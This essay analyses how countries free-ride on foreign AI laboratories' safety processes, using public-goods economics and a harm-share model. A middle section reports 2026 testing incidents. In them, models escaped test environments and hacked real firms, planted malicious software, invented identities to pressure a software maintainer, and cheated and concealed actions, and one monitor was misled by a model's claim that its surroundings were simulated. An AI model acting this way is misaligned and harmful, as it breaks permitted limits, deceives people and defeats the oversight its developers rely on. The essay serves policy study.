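# Free-riding on foreign developers' safety processes when AI harms are global

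## What does free-riding on another country's lab safety mean?

A country free-rides on AI safety when it is protected by careful AI laboratories abroad but does less than its share at home. The problem arises because some dangers of advanced AI begin inside the laboratory, during training, testing and in-house use, and the resulting harm can cross borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such cross-border effects among the problems that are harder for countries to handle without strong international coordination.

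Suppose two countries each have one frontier developer, a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Country A requires its developer to test every new model before employees use it, and to monitor it afterwards. Country B has no such rule. Testers in A find that a new model, given a long programming task, breaks into computers it has no permission to use. The engineers hold it back and fix it. Without the test, the model might have broken into systems anywhere, including B's banks and hospitals. A's developer paid for the testing and lost some weeks, while B's citizens became safer at no cost to B.

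A's rule is hypothetical, but people have proposed similar ones. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says he is cautious about new regulation, but he considers a requirement that labs evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors among the more practical ideas. His doubts are about who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them.

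### The terms

A safety process is what a developer does while building and using a model, such as testing and monitoring it, securing its files and deciding when to stop. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever sells the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet operational. A model in internal deployment already does work such as writing the company's code or helping to design the next model.

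*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will do such work before anyone else can buy them, and that some may stay in-house for as long as they are used. A rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale would then apply to these systems late or not at all.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision. The example has two, since A's testing benefits B's citizens and B's lack of testing puts A's citizens at risk. Neither government had any particular reason to count its effect on the other country's citizens.

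A benefit of this kind is a global public good when it reaches all countries, including those that did not help produce it. The textbook definition has two parts: one country's enjoyment of the good leaves no less for the others, and nobody can exclude a country from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish do not qualify, because every catch leaves fewer for others. Neither does a satellite network, because its owner can refuse to connect a customer. A lower chance of a laboratory accident with worldwide effects meets both parts of the definition. The things that produce it often do not, because A can keep its best safety engineers, its computing time and even its testing software to itself.

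Free-riding means benefiting from others' efforts while contributing less than one's share, whatever the motive. B's government may be lax because it is counting on A. It may also think the danger is small or be persuaded by its laboratory's lobbyists, and in either case it would be just as lax if A had no rule. B is free-riding in all these cases, but the remedy differs. A promise from A to stay strict only if B becomes strict might move a government that is counting on A, but it would have little effect on one that does not believe in the danger.

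### Products and processes

Scholars of trade and regulation have a theory about when international competition makes rules stricter and when it makes them weaker. Much of it rests on the distinction between product standards and process standards. A product standard governs the properties of the thing sold, such as how much a car may pollute. A process standard governs how the producer makes the thing, and it may leave no trace in what the buyer receives. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) quotes the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's example that steel from a furnace with high sulphur dioxide emissions is "indistinguishable from steel produced with the most expensive emission controls".

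AI rules include both product standards and process standards. A rule that a chatbot must refuse to help anyone build a weapon is a product standard, because an inspector in any country can type in some requests and see how it responds. A rule that a developer must monitor a model while its own staff use it is a process standard. An inspector can't check compliance by questioning the model, because a model from a laboratory with no monitoring could give the same answers as one from a laboratory with excellent monitoring.

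Strict rules for products can spread through trade. A government with a large, rich market can set a tight limit on car exhaust and turn away cars that exceed it, which it can justify because those cars would pollute the local air. Foreign carmakers who want to sell there build cleaner cars. Once they have paid for the redesign, they would rather make one version than two, and a strict rule at home would hurt domestic rivals who have not yet paid. So some of them lobby for one, sometimes in alliance with environmentalists. David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state whose car emission standards most other US states quickly followed. Cars suit the mechanism well because licensing them is very expensive and, as Holzinger and Knill point out in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, manufacturers want to go through it only once. Evans (2018), in *Book Review*,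 a review of Vogel's history of California's environmental policy, remarks that seeing others follow eased Californians' own worries about free-riding.

The effect has conditions. The strict market has to be large relative to the exporter's home market, and compliance has to cost less than access is worth. When the European Community banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, the United States lost an important export market and left its own rules as they were. (On a European scale the mechanism usually goes by the name "Brussels effect", and the EU's AI Act is an obvious candidate for it.)

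Most process rules get no such help from trade. Scharpf (2001), in *What Have We Learned?*, explains that under the EU's free-trade rules, a member state cannot refuse a harmless product because it dislikes how the foreign factory operates. Exporters therefore lose no sales over their processes, and neither they nor their customers have a reason to push for common rules. Meanwhile, a strict rule raises costs only for domestic producers. Holzinger and Knill give the example of emission limits for large combustion plants. Strict limits require filters, which raise the price of the country's steel, so foreign steelmakers without filters can undersell it. The government may then lower its standard to the foreign level to protect its industry.

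American scholars call a similar loosening of rules the "Delaware effect". A company could take its legal charter from any state and do business in all of them, so states loosened their corporate law to attract the fees, and Delaware attracted the most companies.

Theory predicts a race to the bottom, but the evidence fits that prediction only loosely. Holzinger and Knill, reviewing the literature, find case studies of races to the top and no systematic confirmation of a race to the bottom. According to the studies that Vogel and Kagan survey, environmental rules have had little influence on where firms locate, partly because compliance costs little compared with a firm's other expenses. Competition may still hold standards below what voters want, even if they rise for decades, because governments fear losing business, and it is hard to say how strict the standards would otherwise have been.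 Vogel and Kagan also cite work on the EU which found that harmonised product standards ended up near the level of the greener members, while harmonised process standards often just codified what most members already did.

The line between the two kinds of rule can also blur. Scharpf notes that after the outbreak of mad cow disease, shoppers began to care what farmers fed their cattle, and so came to see the process as part of the product. The same would happen with AI if customers refused to buy from unmonitored laboratories. But customers would need a way to find out what happens inside those laboratories, and Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders mostly lack one. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors generate information about a model on the market, but when a model is deployed internally, regulators and the public depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

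### Why factories have neighbours and laboratories have the world

If process rules cost money and trade does nothing to support them, something else must keep them in place. The usual explanation is that smoke and dirty water hurt the people who live near the factory, and those people vote. Even where the state is weak, they can put pressure on the company themselves. Vogel and Kagan cite the World Bank researcher David Wheeler, who found that poor communities often pressed polluting companies to clean up without much help from government, and that air quality improved in major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States while trade was growing.

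An example with invented figures shows how much of this depends on where the victims live. A steel mill's smoke does $100 million of damage a year, all of it to people in the mill's own country. A filter that would stop the smoke costs $40 million a year, which the same people pay through higher steel prices and lower wages. The filter would leave them $60 million a year better off, so a government that wants their votes requires it.

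If the mill were near the border and a steady wind carried 90% of its smoke into the next country, the damage would still be 100 million and the filter would still cost 40 million. But voters at home would be paying 40 million to save themselves 10 million, and the people who would save the other 90 million vote in the other country. The harm share, the fraction of the total expected harm that falls on the host country, would have dropped from 100% to 10%. The filter would still be as good an investment for the two countries together, but the host government would no longer have a reason to order it.

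Countries seem to free-ride in a similar way on shared rivers. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, modelled the location of major dams around the world and found more of them some distance upstream of a foreign country, where part of the damage crosses the border. They found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduce this pattern. The evidence on pollution is weaker. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) compares readings from United Nations monitoring stations on international and domestic rivers. The results suggest that free-riding may raise pollution substantially, but the estimates change when the analysis accounts for fixed differences between countries. Some of the extra pollution may therefore come from countries that would pollute a river whether or not they shared it.

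An AI laboratory resembles the mill at the border in that most of the people it could hurt may live abroad. But the wind carries the mill's smoke away from its neighbours, whereas an AI accident with worldwide effects would endanger the host country's citizens along with everyone else. Suppose B holds a twentieth of the world's people and the harm would fall evenly. B's harm share is then only 5 percent, yet each of its citizens may be in as much danger as if the harm stopped at the border. They have just as much reason to want a careful laboratory, but their combined interest in safety is far smaller than that of all the potential victims, and the cost of the care still falls on B.

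Local voters also put less pressure on politicians over an AI laboratory than over a polluting mill. People who live beside a mill can see and smell its smoke, but people who live near a laboratory can't tell from the street that its staff have started using an untested model, so they don't complain to politicians about it.

When a mill installs a filter, its neighbours get clean air. But if B's voters forced their own laboratory to be careful, they would still face the risk from every careless laboratory elsewhere. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of legal liability for cross-border AI harms, makes the same point about AI generally, that states with comparatively robust governance stay exposed through shared infrastructure, supply chains and data flows. A strict rule would give B's voters only part of the safety they want, though they would bear the rule's whole burden.

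### Two predictions

Two opposite forecasts start from these facts. In the first, everyone demands care because everyone is exposed. No government can shield its own population from harms its own laboratories cause, so each host country has a selfish reason to be strict. If the danger is large enough, that reason is sufficient whatever other countries do. Blomquist and colleagues connect this possibility to the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which some members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it even if nobody else contributes. Great powers might gain that much from AI safety.

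According to the other forecast, each government waits for the others to act. A strict government would bear the whole burden of its own rules but receive only a fraction of the benefit, and it would receive its share of the benefit from foreign strictness even if it did nothing. Blomquist and colleagues also describe this, as the familiar reason countries and companies underinvest in public goods. If every government reasons this way, they all end up with laxer laboratories than any of them would have chosen for the world as a whole.

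On the first forecast, country B's government sees that its own laboratory endangers its people and writes a rule much like country A's. On the second, it sees the same danger but doesn't regulate the laboratory, because A has already removed some of that danger.

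## How does harm from inside a laboratory reach other countries?

Both forecasts assume that an accident in one country's laboratory can hurt people everywhere else. An engineered virus might spread to every country. A model that breaks into one company hurts only that company and its customers, but nobody knows beforehand which country the company will be in, so every country carries some of the risk. The harm share covers both cases because it counts expected harm, which is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.

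If a harm falls evenly on people, the host country's share of it is roughly that country's share of the world's population, which is about 4 percent for the United States, 17 percent for China and just under 1 percent for Britain. If the harm falls on computers and money, share of the world economy is a better guide. The American figure then rises to about a quarter and the British one to 3 or 4 percent, while China's stays about the same. Neither measure fits a harm that somebody aims at a particular country.

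### Models that attack outsiders during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

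Anthropic's tests were hacking exercises against fictional targets. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database of live data. Another put malicious software in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, including one belonging to a security company, which the model then broke into. The third, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

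The attacks took hours, but the victims learned of them much later. The earliest of the three happened in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as severe.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. Its September assessment of all four incidents withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now thought the models had tended to misread evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise,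 and it still believed that a properly sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents. A foreign government deciding how worried to be had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account, which changed within two months.

Other developers have had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

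An accident can start outside the developer's own country. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models that American companies build. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, during a test in which the models had deliberately been given internet access. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. They had also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, did this. If the maintainer had accepted the code, users of the software in any country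 could have been at risk.

It is harder to say how much harm crossed a border, because Anthropic has not named the organisations that its models broke into, or their countries. The best-known victim, Hugging Face, has its headquarters in New York, in the same country as the laboratory. The evidence for a global risk comes from how the models found their targets. They went after organisations with a matching name, systems where a scan found a weakness, or whoever installed a package, and none of these depends on nationality. If the victims are close to a random draw from the world's poorly protected computers, perhaps a quarter to a half of the expected harm from an American laboratory's tests stays in the United States, which has many companies online. For a British laboratory, the share that stays in Britain would be a few percent.

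### Theft

A thief who copies a model's files, or the methods behind it, can run the model without the developer's monitoring. The host country's careful process then protects nobody from that copy. The thief decides who gets hurt, and may be a criminal gang looking for money or a government looking for an advantage over a rival.

The leading developers can probably keep out criminal gangs. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises security reviews that the Financial Times obtained. The reviews place both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale measures how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At level 3, a company can stop criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working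 for a state.

If a rival of the United States stole an American model, American companies and agencies would be obvious targets, and the United States would lose some of its technical lead. Its share of the harm could well be half or more, far above either yardstick, so theft is the route that gives a host government the strongest selfish reason to be strict. But the rival might instead use the model against a neighbour that has no AI industry. It might also publish the files, which nobody could then take back. The copying could be finished within days, and the harm might begin immediately or only years later, possibly before the developer notices the theft.

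### Loss of control inside the company

Anthropic's hacking tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data. A model in internal deployment often has such access because its work requires it. If the model pursued a goal its developers had not intended, and they could no longer stop or correct it, the developer would probably be the first victim. Harm could then spread abroad through the company's products, for instance if the model planted a flaw in code that customers in fifty countries installed. The model might also reach outside computers directly, as the models in the tests did.

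Of the 2026 incidents, the Hugging Face hack came closest to this. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". Its agents organised themselves to break out, cheated on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. They were in a test and trying to score well on their assigned tasks, so the incident is only indirect evidence about a model with ambitions of its own.

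Monitoring could catch such behaviour early, but it does not always work. When Anthropic tried out a new monitor on the records of its own incidents, the monitor missed the case of the booby-trapped software. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor believed it. (A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.)

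*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three extreme outcomes that are often conflated: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen amid material prosperity. It notes that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically reach everyone. An argument for extinction has to explain why no population would survive and adapt.

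The share of harm that falls on other countries depends on the type of catastrophe. If an American laboratory caused human extinction, about 96 percent of the dead would be foreigners. A collapse of computer networks would hit rich, highly connected countries hardest, so the American share might be a quarter or more, while a poor farming region might suffer comparatively little. The harm from a gradual loss of influence is the hardest to divide among countries, since it could take decades and it isn't obvious which countries would lose influence first. All of these figures assume that the outcome occurs, and its likelihood is the most disputed part of the subject.

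### Dangerous knowledge

An unreleased model can also create danger through what it discovers. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods.

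The companies did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had begun in the summer. The Trump administration asked the developers to pause the work, but it is unclear whether they all did.

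In this case, caution in two laboratories protected strangers, whereas carelessness in one laboratory had endangered them in the testing incidents. Much of the world relies on the same few encryption algorithms, so a published method of attack would have put banks in Brazil and Japan at risk along with American ones. By keeping the method secret, the companies protected all of these banks, which makes their restraint a global public good. Publication is otherwise normal in this field. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had described improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, but those attacks affected no system in use.

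The United States can, however, share advance knowledge of the weaknesses with some countries and not with others. Britain was one of the countries it told. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. On the question of who had made the discovery, he referred journalists to the NSA. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that officials and researchers elsewhere in Europe fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge how secure their own systems are.

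A country outside these channels can still protect itself by switching to newer "post-quantum" algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers and which do not share the weaknesses. Any government can tell its banks and ministries to switch without knowing which old algorithm is vulnerable. Whitehouse said about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has this protection. But the switch takes time. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

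Secrecy therefore delays the harm, but nobody knows for how long. The companies point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A less careful laboratory that found the same weaknesses could publish them in an afternoon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the American work and use it to break encryption. If an attack became public, the United States might suffer about a quarter of the damage by the economic measure, and probably less in practice, because its government has had months to prepare.

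Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus would be worse for everyone. A virus could cross borders within weeks, there is no replacement standard to switch to, and the American share of the harm would be closer to 4 percent.

### Harms that stay closer to home

Most of the AI harms that voters already complain about arise where AI is run or used, not inside a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) sorts AI risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, but they can also be sorted by where the harm occurs. A data centre raises electricity demand where it stands. Job losses occur where employers adopt AI, and a chatbot that harms children harms them in the homes where they use it.

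In all of these cases, the same government can reach both the victims and the cause, so it matters little that the developer may be foreign. If a chatbot from abroad gives children dangerous advice, their parents can demand a law, and the government can test the chatbot and ban it from the market. The ordinary politics is the same as for the steel mill and its neighbours, and it results in a product standard. Fraud fits less neatly because a scammer can work from another continent, but the victim's government can still set rules for the banks and phone companies that the scammer has to go through. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the extent of fraud is limited.

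Because these harms are visible to the public, they may well prompt the first strict AI laws in many countries. There is little reason to expect those laws to cover the laboratory as well. A developer could make its chatbot safe for children and still run its hacking tests on machines accidentally connected to the internet. Local anger might help indirectly, if it leads a government to set up a regulator with the staff and legal powers to inspect laboratories later.

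The American shares in the table are rough guesses from the two yardsticks.

| Harm | Where it falls, and how fast | Share falling on the US if the laboratory is American | What another country's government can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test attacks outside systems | Poorly protected computers anywhere, within hours | A quarter to a half | Improve its own computer security |
| A state steals a model or a method | The thief's targets, at once or years later | Half or more if the thief is a rival of the US | Improve its own computer security |
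| A developer loses control of an internal model | The developer first, then possibly everyone, over days to decades | From 4 percent (extinction) to a quarter or more (collapse of networks) | Very little |
| An attack on common encryption becomes public | Everyone who relies on the algorithm, within days or weeks | A quarter, or less with advance warning | Switch to post-quantum algorithms |
| Instructions for a dangerous virus get out | Everyone, within weeks or months of a release | About 4 percent | Prepare vaccines and disease monitoring |
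| Fraud | Wherever scammers find victims, within days | In line with use | Set rules for banks, phone companies and AI products |
| Harm to children | Homes where children use the product, over months | In line with use | Regulate or ban the product |
| Job losses | Wherever employers adopt AI, over years | In line with use | Change taxes, training and labour law |
| Data centre costs | Neighbours and electricity customers, over years | Nearly all, if the centre is in the US | Refuse permits for centres on its own soil |

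## Would each country's self-interest be enough to make it strict?

A government that counts only harm to its own citizens will require safety measures until the next one would cost more than the harm to them that it would prevent. A host country that would suffer only a small share of the global harm can stop early. But if the total harm is large enough, even a small share of it may justify every precaution a laboratory could take.

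### The harm-share model

Suppose a government decides how many weeks its laboratory must spend testing each new model. Call the number of weeks s, and suppose each week prevents the same amount of expected harm worldwide, B. The first weeks are cheap, because the laboratory already has the staff and the computers. Later weeks hold up a product that customers are waiting for. A simple formula for a cost that climbs in this way is cs²/2, where c sets how fast it climbs. If the country's harm share is θ (the Greek letter theta), its net gain from the testing is

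θBs − cs²/2

The gain is largest when another week of testing would cost exactly what it saves at home. That week costs cs and saves θB, so the government chooses s = θB/c. If it counted everybody's harm in full, it would choose s = B/c.

In the table, B is $1 billion and c is $100 million. Testing then costs $100 million a week by the end of the first week and $1 billion a week by the end of the tenth.

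| Harm share (θ) | Weeks of testing the host chooses | Cost to the host | Harm prevented worldwide | Shortfall from the world's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $5 billion | $10 billion | None |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | $313 million | $2.5 billion | 75% |
| 0.04 | 0.4 (about three days) | $8 million | $400 million | 96% |

The host always tests for θ times as long as the world would choose, so the shortfall is exactly 1 − θ. The danger and the cost of testing cancel out of this ratio. If the danger doubles, the host tests for twice as long, but the world would too, so the host still falls short by the same percentage.

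That neat result depends on the cost formula. If the cost rose with the cube of the effort, the shortfall would be 1 − √θ, which is 50 percent for a harm share of 0.25 and 80 percent for 0.04. The loss to the world is also smaller than the missing weeks suggest, because the missing weeks are the expensive ones. In the table, the country with a quarter of the harm does a quarter of the testing but delivers about 44 percent of the net benefit that the full ten weeks would bring. (The model also assumes that a week of testing is worth the same whatever foreign laboratories do, which need not be true.)

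### A small share of an enormous harm

The model puts no upper limit on useful testing, but real testers eventually run out of worthwhile tests. Suppose this happens after ten weeks. If each week prevents $25 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, a country that bears 4 percent of the harm saves $1 billion at home from every week, enough to pay for even the tenth. It therefore does all ten weeks of testing, and the gap disappears.

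Self-interest might well be enough to make a country strict about a catastrophe that would kill everyone. American agencies assess safety rules using the "value of a statistical life", which they infer from how much people will pay, or how much extra wage they demand, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is around the figure the agencies use. There are about 340 million Americans, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected American deaths, worth about $3.4 trillion. That is $10,000 per person, or roughly 12 percent of a year's national output, without counting the deaths of foreigners.

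Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more careful version of this argument for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put at 17 percent or more the chance that a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people over the next century. On that estimate, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. They propose a ten-year programme that would cost the United States less than $400 billion, which they expect to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

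Shulman and Thornley deliberately choose assumptions that count against the programme. If the catastrophe happens, each American has only a five-in-nine chance of dying, and each life is valued at $7 million. The government pays the full cost at the start, while the benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7 percent a year. The programme is still worth $646 billion to Americans. Under the assumptions they think more reasonable, its benefits are over twenty times its cost.

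The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. Most of the budget goes on pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion goes on AI safety and governance. The argument therefore supports funding AI safety research more directly than it supports requiring a company to hold back a finished model for three months.

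In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers only the danger from AI. Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Jones also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation values an American life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

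Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk from zero to 2 percent. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs, which for the United States is nearly $300 billion a year. It was zero in a third, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it.

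### The privileged group

If the United States gains this much, it might pay for safety even if nobody else contributed, which would make the world a privileged group in Olson's sense. Similarly, a shipping company that accounts for most of the traffic through a strait might build a lighthouse alone, and every fishing boat there would use the light for free.

If a measure is cheap and the danger is extinction, many countries could have enough self-interest to pay for it alone. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the United States would gain 340 times the cost. Britain, with about 69 million people, would gain $690 billion, so it should also be willing to pay the full cost. Britain could fund research that American laboratories might use, but it cannot order them to monitor their models, because a binding rule on a laboratory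 normally has to come from the government of the country that hosts it. So self-interest could produce strict process standards mainly in the United States and China.

Blomquist and colleagues describe how a great power might set and enforce standards that mainly serve its own interests and keep its technological advantage, but also make everybody safer. They warn that uncoordinated decisions by several great powers could also contribute to a race and undo some of the benefit.

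A privileged group gets some of the public good, but it may not get enough. The shipping company will pay for a lamp that its own captains can see, but it has no reason to buy a brighter one for boats further out. Likewise, the country with a harm share of 0.25 is willing to pay on its own for no more than two and a half weeks of testing.

### Reasons to do less

All of these sums depend on a probability that a government can reject. By Jones's formula, if the extinction risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best amount to spend is nothing. Well-informed people disagree by more than this tenfold difference about comparable dangers. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), debated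 threats to humanity. For extinction caused by advanced biotechnology, Clancy estimates that the specialists' annual risk was 140 times the superforecasters', even though the two groups had discussed the questions together. If opinion on AI were split as widely, a measure worth $3.4 trillion by the higher estimate would be worth about $24 billion by the lower one. That would still justify a lot of testing, but perhaps not a long pause in development.

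Discounting matters less for AI catastrophes than for climate change, where much of the damage is generations away. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2022 draft estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide were $340, $190 and $120 at discount rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent, according to E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon*. An AI catastrophe ten years away is discounted by only 18 percent at a rate of 2 percent, and by about half at 7 percent.

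Politicians may not look as far ahead as economists do. Shulman and Thornley point out that few voters know much about these risks, so a politician who spends money on reducing them wins little support. Citizens also face a free-rider problem, because someone who campaigns for a safer world gives up time and money but shares the benefit with everyone who didn't campaign. A country can therefore have an overwhelming interest in safety even though hardly anyone there has a personal interest in working for it.

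A government also knows that its own rules won't reduce the risk from foreign laboratories. In Jones's model, the spender can act on all of the risk, but a real government can regulate only its own laboratories. Suppose foreign laboratories account for half the risk, and careful rules could remove half of the rest. The government can then remove a quarter of the total. In Jones's results, the best amount to spend depends heavily on this share. It is 15.8 percent of GDP a year if spending can remove half of the risk, 5.9 percent if it can remove a fifth, and zero if it can remove only a tenth.

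A given safety improvement at home is just as valuable when foreign developers are careless, at least while the risks add up. Cutting the risk from American laboratories by 0.1 percentage points prevents 340,000 expected American deaths whether or not Chinese laboratories are careful. But foreign risk limits how large an improvement the government can buy, so estimates based on the total risk, as most published ones are, overstate what one country gets for its money.

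### Buying protection at home

A government can also protect its citizens from the effects of an accident instead of trying to prevent it. It can pay hospitals to improve their computer security, or stockpile protective equipment in case somebody releases an engineered virus. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central to a broad range of measures that also includes making models safe. Jackson (2026), in the RAND Corporation paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience as a source of national advantage and a core element of a competitive AI strategy.

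A self-interested government may choose the spending that prevents the most harm at home, even if another option would prevent more harm worldwide. Suppose that spending $100 million on monitoring the country's laboratory would prevent $2 billion of harm worldwide, $500 million of it at home. Spending the same money on hospital security would prevent $700 million of harm, all of it at home. The government chooses hospital security, which leaves the world $1.3 billion worse off than monitoring would have.

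Once the hospitals are safer, the government also has less reason to be strict. If a country halves the damage that a stray AI could do inside its borders, it halves what it gains from each week of testing. In the model, it then requires half as many weeks of testing, even though foreigners are in as much danger as before.

Resilience spending works only against harms that a country can keep out or withstand. Switching to post-quantum encryption protects a country's banks whatever foreign laboratories do, but a country can buy very little at home to protect itself against a model that has escaped human control. Some resilience spending also helps foreigners. If the United States pays for repairs to widely used open-source software, a hospital in Kenya that runs the same software can install them too.

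### How the United States has counted foreign harm

So far the model has assumed that governments ignore harm to foreigners. American carbon accounting offers a good check on this assumption, because carbon dioxide from an American power station warms every country and US agencies have had to estimate the damage in dollars. They use the social cost of carbon, which EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) defines as the monetary value of the net harm to society from emitting one metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. Agencies have used it to judge whether a proposed rule, such as a fuel-efficiency standard for cars, is worth its cost. According to Greenstone (2023), in *US Climate Policy in a Global Context*, agencies had used it to help set more than 80 regulations by 2017, with total benefits of $1 trillion.

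When estimating the cost of carbon emissions, the Obama administration counted damage anywhere in the world. In 2017 the Trump administration switched to counting only damage inside the United States. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, compares the two estimates for a ton emitted in 2020, both at a 3 percent discount rate. The global figure is $50 and the domestic one is $7, so the American share of the harm is about 14 percent. A rule that cut emissions at $20 a ton would pass a cost-benefit test under the first administration and fail it under the second, even though the total damage per ton was the same.

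The Biden administration went back to counting global damage in 2021, at about the earlier value. In 2022 the EPA proposed raising it to $190. The increase came from updated climate and economic models and lower discount rates, so it isn't evidence of greater concern for foreigners. In May 2025, the White House regulatory office reversed course again in a memo to agencies. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, tells them to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more and, in nearly all cases, to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

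Even the domestic figure is uncertain. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates of the damage that a ton emitted in 2030 would do to the United States alone. Three existing models give between $21 and $36. The paper's own estimate, which combines lost economic output with deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfire smoke, is $46 to $99. The Institute for Policy Integrity gives the EPA's global value as $210 for a ton emitted in 2024. The American share could therefore range from a tenth to nearly half, though the comparison is rough because the years and the damages counted differ.

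Kopits and colleagues also point out that harm abroad can hurt the United States through supply chains, foreign investments and threats to national security. A full calculation of US self-interest would include these effects, which could be large for AI. An attack that closed the ports of Rotterdam and Singapore would cost American companies a great deal, even if no computer in the United States was affected.

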